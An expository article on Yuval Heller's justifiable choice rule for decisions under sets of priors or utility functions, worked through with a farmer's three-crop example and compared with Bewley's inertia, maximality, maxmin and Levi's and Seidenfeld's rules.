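# Heller's justifiable choice rule for decisions under sets of beliefs

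## What the rule permits

Justifiable choice is a rule for an agent who has several estimates of how likely events are, or several scales for how good the outcomes would be, and has not settled on one. The rule permits any option that is best according to at least one of these estimates or scales. The economist Yuval Heller proposed it in *Justifiable choice* (2012) as an alternative to the usual assumption in decision theory that people choose by maximising a preference ranking.

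A farmer has to pick a crop without knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. The two kinds of year are *states*, and each crop is an *act*, an option whose payoff depends on which state occurs. A *prior* assigns a probability to each state, and the *set of priors*, written P, contains every prior the agent treats as admissible. An act's *expected utility* under a given prior is its average payoff, with each state weighted by its probability. A *menu*, written K, is the set of acts available in one decision. A *mixture* is a lottery over acts, such as tossing a coin and planting one crop on heads and another on tails. A *choice correspondence* gives, for each menu, the act or acts the agent is willing to choose from it.

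### Why hold more than one prior

In orthodox theory, the farmer has a single prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) collects the reasons for allowing more than one, several of which concern thin evidence. For example, suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while another, whose bias is unknown, has never been tossed. An agent with a single prior will probably assign heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, which does not show how much evidence supports each estimate. A set of priors can represent the difference by assigning only 0.5 to the tested coin and every value from 0 to 1 to the untested one. Defenders of single priors reply that the agent still learns differently about the two coins, because one more head barely changes the estimate for the tested coin but changes the other a good deal. That is true, but it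 gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin today, and such a preference does not seem unreasonable.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg proposed a test of that sort of preference. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many experimental subjects would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. If the set of priors lets the probability of blue range from 0 to 2/3, some priors support the first choice and others support the second, so justifiable choice permits the pattern. It also permits the reverse pattern, so it cannot explain why people lean towards known odds. How many people do so is uncertain, since a few experiments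 have found the pattern to be less common than its fame suggests.

Multiple priors can also come from disagreement. A committee whose members hold different probabilities can keep all of them as a set instead of averaging them. One known problem with averaging is that when members differ in both their probabilities and their values, no single compromise respects every preference they all share.

An agent with several priors will face pairs of acts that it can neither rank nor judge equally good. Economists call the agent's preferences *incomplete* and the two acts *incomparable* for it. Incomparability differs from indifference, in which the agent also prefers neither act but has judged them equally good.

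A small improvement to one option can break a tie under a single prior but leave both options permitted under a set of priors. Suppose crop A pays 1 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, while crop B pays the reverse. A farmer who puts the probability of a wet year at exactly 0.5 is indifferent between them, so a subsidy of 0.1 on crop A makes A the better choice. If the farmer's priors instead range from 0.3 to 0.7, the same subsidy leaves both crops permitted, because B is still better under some priors. At 0.35, for example, subsidised A is worth 0.45 and B is worth 0.65. Only a subsidy above 0.4 would make A better under every prior.

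Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that an observer can tell indifference from indecision by comparing both options with a third, provided the theory relaxes its standard consistency requirement. Economists had commonly held that choices cannot reveal this difference, since an undecided agent still chooses something. An agent that is indifferent between x and y treats them alike against every other option, whereas an undecided agent may prefer some z, such as x plus a few dollars, to x but not to y.

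### The formula and the three crops

Write E_p(f) for the expected utility of act f under prior p. Heller's rule is then

$$C(K)=\bigcup_{p\in P}\ \arg\max_{f\in K}\ E_p(f)$$

Applying the rule means finding, for each prior in P, the act or acts in K with the highest expected utility, then pooling the results. If P contains a single prior, the rule is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, ties included. Adding priors can permit more acts but never fewer. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already proposed the same formula for convex sets of priors, meaning sets that contain every weighted average of their members.

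Heller calls each way of evaluating the options a *justification* and lets the agent use any of its justifications in any decision. A farmer may therefore use one prior to decide what to plant this year and another the next. The formula does not predict which justification the farmer will use, or how often.

A second version of the rule holds probabilities fixed and lets values vary. The options are lotteries with known odds, and a set of utility functions, each a numerical scale for the outcomes, replaces P. For example, a patient might know the success rate of every treatment but be unable to say how much a year of life is worth compared with a year without pain. The rule permits each treatment that has the highest expected utility on at least one of the patient's scales.

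A third crop, C, illustrates the version with priors. It pays 0.4 in both wet and dry years. If p is the probability of a wet year, A is worth p, B is worth 1 − p, and C is worth 0.4. The farmer's priors again run from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Menu | What the rule permits | Values of p at which each crop is best |
|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | A and C | A from 0.4 to 0.7; C from 0.3 to 0.4 |
| {B, C} | B and C | B from 0.3 to 0.6; C from 0.6 to 0.7 |
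| {A, B} | A and B | A from 0.5 to 0.7; B from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| {A, B, C} | A and B | A from 0.5 to 0.7; B from 0.3 to 0.5; C at none |

The rule permits C when the only other option is A, because a farmer who puts p at 0.35 expects 0.35 from A and 0.4 from C. It also permits C when the only other option is B, because a farmer who puts p at 0.65 expects 0.35 from B. When all three crops are available, the rule does not permit C, because the better of A and B has an expected value of at least 0.5 whatever p is.

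There is a case for excluding C. The farmer's only reason to plant C instead of A was the fear of a dry year, but B does better in a dry year, and the only reason to plant C instead of B was the fear of a wet year, when A does better. The case can also be made without a prior, because a coin toss between A and B has an expected payoff of 0.5 in either kind of year.

The rule treats a safe crop this way whenever its payoff is at least 0.3 and below 0.5. From 0.5 to 0.7 the rule permits all three crops, and above 0.7 it permits only the safe one.

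### Why no ranking reproduces these choices

The standard test of consistency in economics is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, or WARP. Suppose an agent chooses x from a menu that also contains y. WARP then requires that whenever the agent chooses y from a menu that also contains x, it chooses x as well. "Chooses" here means "is willing to choose", so ties don't violate WARP.

The farmer's choices violate WARP. The farmer may choose crop C from {A, C} and crop A from {A, B, C}. WARP therefore requires that C also be acceptable from {A, B, C}, but adding B makes C unacceptable while A remains acceptable.

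An agent's choices satisfy WARP if and only if they come from picking the top of one ranking that is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) credits this result to Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. The farmer's choices break WARP, so no such ranking can produce them.

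Even a ranking that leaves some pairs of crops unranked cannot reproduce these choices. Suppose the farmer may choose any crop that no other crop on the menu beats. The rule permits both crops in each of the three pairs, so the ranking cannot place either one above the other. Nothing on the full menu then beats C, so the farmer should be willing to plant it, but the rule does not permit C on that menu. Giving up transitivity does not help, because the argument does not assume it.

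In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, a study of people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) give the general condition that crop C violates. If an agent guided by an incomplete ranking would be willing to take an option on a menu when it is paired separately with each option they might choose from that menu, they must also be willing to take it from the whole menu. The rule permits C when it is paired with A or with B, but excludes it from the menu of all three.

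Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009), in *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty*, start with the same three payoffs and probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75, then raise the safe option's payoff from 0.4 to 0.5. Both options are still permitted in every two-way choice. However, the safe option is now also permitted in the choice from all three, because it ties with the other two at a probability of 0.5. Two agents, one offered the poorer safe option and one the better, would therefore look identical in every two-way choice but differ on the full menu, so no procedure that uses only two-way choices can recover the rule, whether or not it produces a ranking.

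Lehrer and Teper (2011), in *Justifiable preferences*, study a pairwise relative of Heller's rule, on which an agent prefers f to g if some prior gives f the higher expected utility. Different comparisons can therefore rely on different priors. On this definition the farmer prefers C to A because C has the higher expected utility under the prior 0.35, and prefers C to B because C has the higher expected utility under the prior 0.65. Heller's rule permits C only if C does at least as well as both A and B under a single prior, and the farmer has no such prior.

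### From framing to menus

Heller, now a professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, began circulating the paper two years before completing a doctorate at Tel Aviv University. The first working paper is dated 10 June 2009 and already contains both versions of the rule, one for priors and one for utility functions. Over the next three years, Heller changed the account of what the rule was good for.

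The 2009 abstract presents the rule as a model of framing and anchoring. On this account, people often have incomplete preferences, and a detail they notice while choosing, which doesn't affect the payoffs, triggers one particular justification. A farmer might plant B after seeing cracked soil on the cover of a seed catalogue, and A in another year after seeing a river there.

A later version, also from 2009, opens instead with the *tradeoff contrast effect*, which Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky demonstrated in 1992 in experiments on consumer choice. People become more or less inclined to take an option depending on whether the tradeoffs among the available options make it look like a good bargain. The crops fit this description fairly well. A farmer who moves from A to C gives up 0.6 in a wet year to gain 0.4 in a dry one. If A and C are the only options, that may seem a fair exchange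 for safety. Once B is available, C looks like a bad bargain, because moving from A to B gains as much in a dry year as it loses in a wet one. The fit is loose in one respect. Simonson and Tversky describe a tendency that grows or shrinks, whereas the formula only separates options the agent might choose from those it never will. If B merely made farmers plant C less often, the rule could not represent the change.

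When the paper appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in November 2012, its abstract no longer mentioned framing and anchoring, and the contrast effect remained only as a keyword. The published abstract emphasises choice without preference maximisation. According to the abstract, agents in most models maximise a preference relation even when it is incomplete, as in Truman Bewley's well-known model, whereas Heller's agents have several relations and may act on any of them. The abstract also highlights the condition on observed choices that replaces WARP. This condition compares each option with mixtures of the options the agent chooses.

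## The axiom behind the rule and the theorem it yields

In the working papers, Heller calls this condition the *convex axiom of revealed non-inferiority*. It rests on one definition. An option x is *revealed inferior* to y if the agent never chooses x when y is in the menu or is a mixture of its options. The axiom requires the agent to be willing to choose an option if it is revealed inferior to no mixture of the menu's options, where each option counts as a mixture of itself. With conv(K) standing for the menu K plus all mixtures of its options, the axiom is

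$$x\in K\ \text{ and }\ x\ \text{revealed inferior to no}\ y\in \mathrm{conv}(K)\ \Longrightarrow\ x\in C(K)$$

The converse is true by definition, because if the agent would choose x from K, that choice is a counterexample to x being inferior to something in conv(K). The agent's choices from K are therefore exactly the options that are not revealed inferior to anything in conv(K).

The agent must choose an option that is inferior to none of the alternatives. The abstract's phrase "not inferior to all other alternatives" could also be read to mean that one favourable comparison is enough. On that misreading, the farmer would have to accept crop C from {A, B, C}, because C is not revealed inferior to A.

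On the correct reading, the farmer may reject C because of the coin toss between A and B. The coin toss is worth 0.5 under every prior, and C is worth 0.4. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so any menu whose options can be mixed to produce the coin toss contains, under each prior, some option worth at least 0.5. C is never the best option on such a menu, so it is revealed inferior to the coin toss. When the menu is {A, C}, the only mixtures combine A with C. At a prior of 0.35, C is better than any mixture that includes some A, so the axiom requires the farmer to accept C.

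Two-way choices among the three crops could not distinguish a safe crop paying 0.4 from one paying 0.5. A choice between the safe crop and the coin toss can, because the farmer rejects the safe crop if it pays 0.4 but accepts it if it pays 0.5, which ties with the coin toss. More generally, for an agent who follows the rule, x is revealed inferior to y exactly when the agent rejects x in a choice between the two.

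### Mixtures of chosen options

Eliaz and Ok had already relaxed WARP with a similar axiom that compares an option with each chosen option separately, not with mixtures of them. The farmer violates that axiom too, because C is acceptable when offered with only A or only B, but not when offered with both.

The published abstract compares each option only with mixtures of *chosen* options. The two wordings agree once choices follow the rule, although the abstract's looks stricter on the agent because x has to pass fewer comparisons before the agent must accept it. Under each prior, the rule permits whatever is best on the menu, so deleting the rejected options never lowers the best available value. If x was worse than the best option under every prior before the deletion, it still is, and by the separation argument given below, some mixture of the remaining options is better than x under every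 prior. For example, suppose the farmer could also plant a crop D that pays 0.45 in both kinds of year. D alone is enough to show that C is inferior, but the rule rejects D too. The coin toss between A and B, both of which the rule permits, is also better than C.

### Which part of WARP survives

WARP is equivalent to Amartya Sen's conditions α and β together, and *Framing of Ambiguity* (Safonov, 2023) uses them to show where models of this kind depart from WARP. Condition α requires that an option the agent would choose from a large menu remain acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it. Heller's rule satisfies α because a prior that makes an option best on the large menu also makes it best on the smaller one. Condition β requires that if the agent would choose both x and y from a small menu and x from a larger one, it must also be willing to choose y from the larger one, and the farmer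 violates this with A and C.

The rule does satisfy a weaker substitute for β, known as *Aizerman's property*: if the agent rejects a newly added option, everything it would have chosen before remains acceptable. This holds because if the new option beat x under a prior that had made x best, the new option would be best under that prior, and the rule would permit it. Combined with α, this property means that a crop the farmer would never plant doesn't affect which other crops the farmer may plant, so B can rule out C only because B is acceptable.

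### The two theorems

Heller's first theorem concerns lotteries with known odds. It keeps the standard axioms of expected utility and replaces WARP with the new axiom. The best known standard axiom is *independence*, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. Heller proves from these axioms that there is a unique convex set of utility functions such that the agent chooses an option if and only if it is best under at least one function in the set. The set is unique only once the functions share a common scale, which can be set by fixing the values of two lotteries, say at 0 and 1, because doubling every number in a utility function changes no choice.

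In the second theorem, which concerns acts, Heller relaxes WARP in a similar way within the standard axioms for subjective expected utility and obtains a unique convex set of priors. An act here delivers a lottery in each state, so a coin toss between two acts is another act. The agent has one utility function. A crop that pays the same in wet and dry years has the same value under every prior, so choices among such crops satisfy WARP and reveal a single utility scale. Safonov makes this an explicit axiom in a broader theory, where each presentation of a problem brings to mind a set of priors and the agent judges each act by the worst of them. Heller's model is the special case in which each presentation brings to mind one prior and the priors together form a convex set.

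Uniqueness means that an observer could in principle work out the farmer's priors from choices alone. Suppose the observer offers crop A against a safe crop and varies what the safe crop pays. The farmer starts to accept the safe crop when it pays 0.3 and stops accepting A once the safe crop pays more than 0.7. Those thresholds are the ends of the range of priors, and convexity implies that the range includes every value between them. Safonov points out that convexity also requires an agent who would choose either f or g from a menu of f, g and a coin toss between them to accept the coin toss as well.

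### How the proof works

Evren (2012) supplies the main step in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, and Heller's theorem for lotteries follows from it. Evren describes Heller's agent as having a strict preference relation that may leave many pairs unranked. In this description, the agent is willing to choose x from K if and only if nothing in conv(K), the set of mixtures of options in K, ranks above x. The remaining step is to show that such an x is best under some utility function.

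The relation has to be transitive, must never rank an option above itself, and must rank at least one pair. It must also satisfy independence and a continuity condition, on which a small enough change to either option does not upset a strict preference. Evren's first theorem states that these conditions hold exactly when there is a compact set of utility functions such that x ranks above y if and only if x has higher expected utility under all of them. (Compact means, roughly, that the set includes its own boundary and does not run off to infinity.)

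Independence is important because it makes only the change from y to x matter, not the starting point. In the crop example, with priors in place of utility functions, a change that gains a in a wet year and b in a dry one is an improvement when 0.3a + 0.7b and 0.7a + 0.3b are both positive. Moving from C to the coin toss gains 0.1 in either year, so it is an improvement. Moving from C to A gains 0.6 in a wet year but loses 0.4 in a dry one, so it is not an improvement, because the expected change is −0.1 when the probability of a wet year is 0.3.

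The next step uses a separating hyperplane, which in two dimensions is just a line with one set on each side of it. List how much each option gains over C at the two extreme priors:

| Option | Gain over C at p = 0.3 | Gain over C at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each row gives a point on a graph, with C at the origin. If the menu is {A, C}, its mixtures lie on the straight segment from C to A, and no point on that segment has two positive coordinates. A line through the origin can therefore separate the segment from the region where both gains are positive. The line's coefficients act as weights on the two priors. Weights of ¾ on 0.3 and ¼ on 0.7 make A's average gain zero, and the weighted average of the priors is 0.4, the prior at which C ties with A. Adding B makes the coin toss available, which has two positive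 coordinates. No line can then separate the mixtures from the positive region, so C is not best under any prior.

Evren's general proof has the same form. It starts with an option x that nothing in conv(K) beats. Each mixture in conv(K) has a list of gains over x, one for each utility function. These lists form a convex set, and none of them has only positive entries. The set of all lists with only positive entries is also convex, so a hyperplane separates the two sets and yields weights under which no mixture has a positive average gain. The option x is therefore best under the weighted average of the utility functions, and the set of utility functions already contains that average if it is convex.

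This covers menus that include all their own mixtures, but a farmer's menu of three crops doesn't include a coin toss between them. Evren extends the result to such menus with a corollary. For any utility function, the best option in K does at least as well as any mixture of options in K, so it is also best in conv(K).

Evren argues that a mixture should count against an option even when nobody offers the mixture, because the agent can always toss a coin. In Evren's example, an academic has to book a restaurant for a visiting speaker who may want meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant is good at meat, another is good at vegetarian dishes, and a third serves both at a lower quality. Tossing a coin to choose between the specialists gives the speaker an even chance of an excellent dinner. If the third restaurant is less than half as good as the right specialist, the coin toss is better whatever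 the speaker likes. The argument depends on judging the toss before the coin lands. After heads, the academic has a table at the meat restaurant, which is worse than the third restaurant if the speaker is vegetarian.

In the proof, one option ranks above another only if it is better under every utility function or prior, so a single tie is enough to make a poor option acceptable. A safe crop paying 0.3 is worse than A under every prior except 0.3, where they tie, yet the rule still permits the farmer to plant it. Evren accepts that this is a normative disadvantage, but argues that it seems necessary for finding all the acceptable options by maximising one function at a time.

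### Being more decisive

Heller's paper also studies when one agent is more decisive than another. On Safonov's definition, the first agent is more decisive if, on every menu, it would choose only options that the second would also choose. Since adding priors never rules out an act, an agent is more decisive than another if the other's set contains all its priors. If the farmer's priors narrow from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.7, C is no longer acceptable alongside A, and no new option becomes acceptable on any menu.

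The converse also holds for agents with the same utility function. Suppose a second farmer's priors run from 0.2 to 0.5. If offered a choice between A and a safe crop paying 0.25, this farmer may plant the safe crop, since A is worth only 0.2 at the lowest prior. The original farmer would never do so. Neither farmer's set contains the other's, and neither farmer is more decisive. A smaller set need not reflect better evidence, since a farmer could also become more decisive by forgetting about droughts.

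A larger set of priors permits more choices, but even with every prior from 0 to 1, the farmer must still reject C from the full menu. The requirement that every justification be available on every menu restricts choices further, as a comparison with an earlier theory shows.

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) also explains inconsistent choices by giving the agent several rankings, but each ranking may apply to only some menus. In one example, a diner chooses chicken over steak, but chooses steak when the menu also includes frogs' legs, which may be a sign of a good kitchen. Two rankings explain these choices, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for menus without them.

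Kalai and colleagues prove that this method can account for any pattern of single choices among N options using N − 1 rankings, and that as N grows, almost every pattern needs that many. They therefore consider an explanation less meaningful the more rankings it uses.

Heller's rule, however many justifications it includes, cannot fit a diner who chooses steak from the three dishes but always insists on chicken from the shorter menu. Any justification that makes steak the best of the three dishes also makes it better than chicken, so the rule requires the diner to be willing to take steak from the shorter menu. A diner who would sometimes do so fits the rule. The rule also cannot fit a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, because the guest takes the medium slice when there are three sizes but refuses it when only the medium and small slices are left. Kalai and colleagues'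 method can fit this guest, and needs only three rankings for eight slices.

### The tradeoff contrast effect in the data

Heller at one stage presented the axiom as a formal statement of the tradeoff contrast effect. An experiment in Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* is similar enough to the crop example to test the connection. Simonson and Tversky gave groups of 51 to 58 students different menus of personal computers, which varied in memory and price, and asked them to choose one. The middle computer was a poor bargain compared with the other two.

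| Computer | Share when all three were available | Share when the choice was 640K or 720K | Share when the choice was 720K or 840K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640K, $1,000 | 48% | 59% | – |
| 720K, $1,225 | 17% | 41% | 43% |
| 840K, $1,400 | 35% | – | 57% |

Among students who chose one of the two cheaper computers, the middle one's share fell from 41% to 26% when the most expensive one was also available. Among those who chose one of the two more expensive computers, the middle one's share fell from 43% to 33% when the cheapest was also available. The researchers ran the same test with different grades of petrol. All four comparisons went in the predicted direction, but only one was significant at the 5% level.

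Suppose a buyer values memory and money in proportion to their amounts. A lottery with a 60% chance of the smallest computer and a 40% chance of the largest gives the same memory on average as the middle computer, at an average price of $1,160, which is $65 less. Under Heller's rule, a buyer unsure whether a kilobyte is worth $1.40 or $2.90 could accept the middle computer when it was paired with either of the others, but would have to reject it when all three were available. Yet 17% of the students chose it from all three. Some of them may not value memory in proportion to its amount, or may not follow the rule, and we cannot tell which from group shares.

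The fall in the middle computer's share is also weak evidence against ordinary preference maximisation. People with fixed but different tastes could produce it, because those who care most about memory would move to the computer with the most memory and those who care most about price would move to the cheapest. Simonson and Tversky found the opposite effect when they made the middle computer a good bargain, with 760K for $1,175. Adding the third computer raised the middle one's share relative to the cheapest from 64% to 72%, and relative to the most expensive from 54% to 74%. That rise is harder to explain with fixed tastes, and also with Heller's rule. For buyers who value memory and money in proportion, the third computer excludes neither of the other two, so the rule cannot represent the change.

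Aizerman's property also means that Heller's rule can represent a contrast effect only when the new option is itself acceptable. In another experiment, Simonson and Tversky offered students $6 or an elegant Cross pen, and 36% chose the pen. When they added an unattractive pen, which only 2% chose, the Cross pen's share rose to 46%, a difference that was only marginally significant. If almost everyone rejects the second pen, the rule implies that adding it leaves almost everyone's acceptable options unchanged.

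## How the rule differs from Bewley's model and other rules for sets of priors

Heller presents justifiable choice as a departure from Truman Bewley's model of incomplete preferences. In both models, the agent has a set of priors and one utility scale, and may be unable to rank two acts. The models differ in what the agent does when this happens.

### Bewley's unanimity preference and inertia

In Bewley's model, the agent prefers act f to act g only if f has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. This *unanimity preference* does not rank any two of the farmer's crops, because each crop is better than each of the others under some priors.

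Bewley fills the gap with an *inertia assumption*: the agent keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every prior. A farmer who already plants crop C keeps planting it even when A and B are available, because A and B are each worth only 0.3 at one end of the range of priors. This farmer would switch to A only for a subsidy of more than 0.1. Heller's rule ignores the status quo and does not permit C on that menu. Under inertia, a farmer who already plants A stays with A, whereas Heller's rule also permits a switch to B.

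Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, compare the unanimity preference to criminal law. A court should convict only if it could convince any reasonable person of the defendant's guilt, and in all other cases the default verdict is "not guilty". Inertia gives the status quo the same role as this default verdict. A farmer choosing the first crop for a new field has no status quo, so inertia gives no guidance.

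### Maximality and justifiable preferences

Without a status quo, the agent can still refuse an option if a single other option in the menu is better under every prior. *Maximality* is the rule that permits all the remaining options.

Maximality and Heller's rule differ mainly in the order of "for every rival" and "some prior", as Bradley notes in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015). Maximality permits an option if, for every rival, there is some prior that makes the option at least as good as that rival. Heller's rule permits an option if there is some prior that makes it at least as good as every rival. The two conditions are the same when there is only one rival, so the rules agree on every pair. If P is convex, Evren's separation argument shows that they also agree on any menu that includes all its own mixtures. They disagree on {A, B, C}, where maximality permits C because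 the farmer can cite one prior against A and another against B, while Heller's rule excludes C because no single prior works against both.

Lehrer and Teper's justifiable preferences also allow a different prior for each comparison. They compare only two acts at a time, so they do not by themselves determine a choice from three. If the farmer accepts any crop that is justifiable against each rival, the resulting rule is again maximality, apart from ties.

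Lehrer and Teper also describe a more general relation with several sets of priors. The agent prefers f to g if f is better under every prior in at least one set. With only one set, this is Bewley's relation, and with one prior in each set, it is the simpler justifiable preference. Suppose the farmer has one set running from 0.3 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.7. A is better than C under every prior in the higher set, B is better than C under every prior in the lower set, and neither set favours C under all its priors. The farmer would then prefer both A and B to C. This rules out choosing C from the full menu, but it also rules out C when A is the only alternative, a case in which Heller's rule permits C.

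Neither maximality nor Heller's rule excludes options that are good only under an extreme prior. In one of Bradley's examples, the agent knows nothing about a coin's bias and can choose between two bets. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays a tiny sum for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet looks like a poor choice, but both rules permit it because it is better for anyone sure that the coin always lands tails. Bradley concludes that passing maximality is necessary for a rational choice but not sufficient.

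### Maxmin and Levi's second tier

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more cautious rule, *maxmin expected utility*, in 1989. The agent finds each act's lowest expected utility across the set of priors and chooses the act for which this value is highest. Crops A and B each have a lowest expected utility of 0.3, while C's expected utility is always 0.4. Maxmin therefore selects only C from the full menu, although C is the one crop that Heller's rule forbids.

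Maxmin also explains the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urn, which Heller's rule does not. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on blue might win with probability 0. A bet on "blue or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "red or yellow" might win with a probability of only 1/3. An agent who judges each bet by its lowest expected value chooses the known odds both times.

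Maxmin violates the independence axiom. The farmer is indifferent between A and B under maxmin, since the lowest value of each is 0.3. Independence then implies indifference between a coin toss that yields A or B and a coin toss that yields B either way. But the first toss is worth 0.5 under every prior, while B can be worth 0.3, so the farmer prefers the first toss.

Gilboa and colleagues use both relations for one agent. The unanimity preference covers choices the agent could convince others are right, and maxmin covers choices that others could not convince the agent are wrong. This informal description of maxmin choices fits Heller's rule at least as well. Suppose a farmer plants A instead of C because a wet year seems 70% likely. If P includes that estimate, nobody can use P to show the farmer that the choice is wrong.

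The first tier of Isaac Levi's theory is *E-admissibility*, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under some admissible prior. With a convex set of priors and one utility function, this is Heller's rule. Levi's version can also handle doubt about probabilities and values together. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* defines an option as E-admissible if some pairing of a probability function with a utility function makes it best, whereas each of Heller's two theorems lets only one of these vary.

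When several options pass the first tier, Levi recommends a second tier that uses maxmin to choose among them. This makes the theory more decisive, but Bradley points out that it violates condition α, which requires an acceptable option to remain acceptable when the menu shrinks. In the crop example, both A and C pass the first tier when the menu is {A, C}, and maxmin then selects C. When the menu is {A, B, C}, the first tier removes C, and maxmin leaves A and B tied. The farmer may therefore plant A when all three crops are available, but not when only A and C are. Heller's rule has no second tier and satisfies α.

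The table applies each rule to three menus. In the last one, a coin toss between A and B is itself an option.

| Rule | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C, coin toss} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heller's rule | A, C | A, B | A, B, coin toss |
| Maximality | A, C | A, B, C | A, B, coin toss |
| Maxmin | C | C | Coin toss |
| E-admissibility, then maxmin | C | A, B | Coin toss |
| Bewley's inertia, starting from C | C | C | Coin toss |

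An experiment that offers people only two options at a time cannot distinguish Heller's rule from maximality. Adding a coin toss between A and B as a third option would not help, because both rules permit A, B and the toss. That design could only test maxmin's prediction that people consistently take the toss. To distinguish Heller's rule from maximality, an experimenter would need to offer a menu like {A, B, C} and see whether people who sometimes choose C from the pairs {A, C} and {B, C} ever choose it from all three. The experimenter would also need to know how much each person values the safe return, since Heller's rule can permit C from the full menu for someone who values that return at 0.5 or more.

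### Sets of priors with gaps

Heller's theorem always yields a convex set of priors. Seidenfeld and colleagues don't require convexity. Their *coherent choice functions* permit any option that is best under at least one prior in a set, and the set can have any shape, including separate points.

Suppose crop C pays 0.6 instead of 0.4. If P is the whole interval from 0.3 to 0.7, the farmer may plant C, because at a prior of 0.5 it is worth 0.6 and the other crops are worth 0.5 each. If P contains only 0.3 and 0.7, B is worth 0.7 under the lower prior and A is worth 0.7 under the higher one, so C is never best and the farmer must reject it.

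The two farmers make the same choices from every pair of acts. The difference between two acts' expected utilities changes linearly as the prior moves from 0.3 to 0.7, so if one act is at least as good as the other anywhere in the interval, it is at least as good at one of the ends. Only choices from larger menus can show whether the set includes the priors in between.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that, for any prior, the choices from some menu show whether that prior is in P. For a prior of 0.4, the menu could contain three crops: A, which pays 1 in a wet year; a safe crop, which pays 0.4; and a weaker version of B, which pays 2/3 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. At a prior of 0.4, all three are worth 0.4. At any higher prior A is worth more than the safe crop, and at any lower prior the weaker B is. The farmer therefore accepts the safe crop if and only if 0.4 is in P. Since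 such a menu exists for every prior, any two different sets of priors lead to different choices on some menu.

The farmer with only two priors violates Heller's axiom. C is revealed inferior to a mixture of A and B only if the mixture is worth more than 0.6 under both priors. Under the prior of 0.3, the mixture must give A less than a 25% chance, and under the prior of 0.7, more than a 75% chance. No mixture meets both conditions, even if it includes some chance of C. The axiom therefore requires the farmer to accept C from the full menu, but the farmer refuses it.

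Seidenfeld and colleagues use a weaker axiom about mixtures, which requires an agent to reject an option from the original menu if the agent would reject it from a menu enlarged to include all mixtures. The farmer with two priors satisfies this axiom, but maximality violates it. Maximality permits choosing the original crop C, which pays 0.4, from {A, B, C}, but not when the coin toss is added to the menu.

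Their case for allowing gaps concerns two medical experts. Treatment X works only if the patient is not allergic, and treatment Y works only if the patient is. One expert puts the chance of an allergy at 0.4 and of sunshine at 0.2. The other puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both think the weather has nothing to do with the allergy. A third option is to give Y if it is sunny and X if it is cloudy, at a cost of 0.01.

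| Option | Value to expert 1 | Value to expert 2 | Value under the average of their priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert believes that the allergy is linked to the weather, and neither would base the decision on the weather. But the average of their priors makes an allergy more likely on sunny days, and under that average the weather option is best. A convex set must include the average, so Heller's axiom requires a doctor who takes both experts seriously to treat paying for a weather report as acceptable.

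This is a good reason to doubt the axiom when the priors come from a committee. It is a weaker reason in the case of the farmer, who has no grounds for admitting 0.3 and 0.7 while ruling out 0.5. The example also depends on choosing the whole weather plan in advance. Seidenfeld and colleagues say that if the doctor could either treat the patient now or pay to learn the weather first, the rules they favour for sequences of decisions would reject waiting, whether or not the set of priors is convex.

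### Why a coin that nobody tosses might matter

The axiom also lets a mixture exclude an option when the mixture is not on the menu. Bradley finds it odd that the farmer, choosing among three crops, should have to reject C because it would be unacceptable on a longer menu that included coin tosses. Bradley also objects that the rule permits C when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but not when both are available. This is like a diner who could order steak when the only other dish was fish, or when it was chicken, but not when the menu offered all three.

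The version with priors has an answer that does not involve a coin. Whatever prior the farmer uses, another crop has a higher expected payoff than C. The coin toss is a convenient way to prove this. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a 1984 theorem by David Pearce, which shows that if an option on a finite menu is not best under any probability distribution, some mixture of the menu's options does better in every state. Here, any lottery that gives A with a probability between 40% and 60%, and B otherwise, pays more on average than C in both wet and dry years.

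A defender of maximality can reply that the farmer need not adopt any one of the priors, even while making a decision. I think this is the main point of disagreement. If the priors are candidates for the right estimate, the farmer knows that C is the wrong crop whichever candidate is right. If the whole set is the farmer's opinion, and no prior in it is more correct than the set, this argument against C has less force.

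In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi rejects the demand that pairwise comparisons settle every choice, and illustrates this with "second worst" options. C comes second in both wet and dry years. Whether that makes it a sensible compromise depends on how it compares with A and B together, which we can't learn by comparing it with each one separately.

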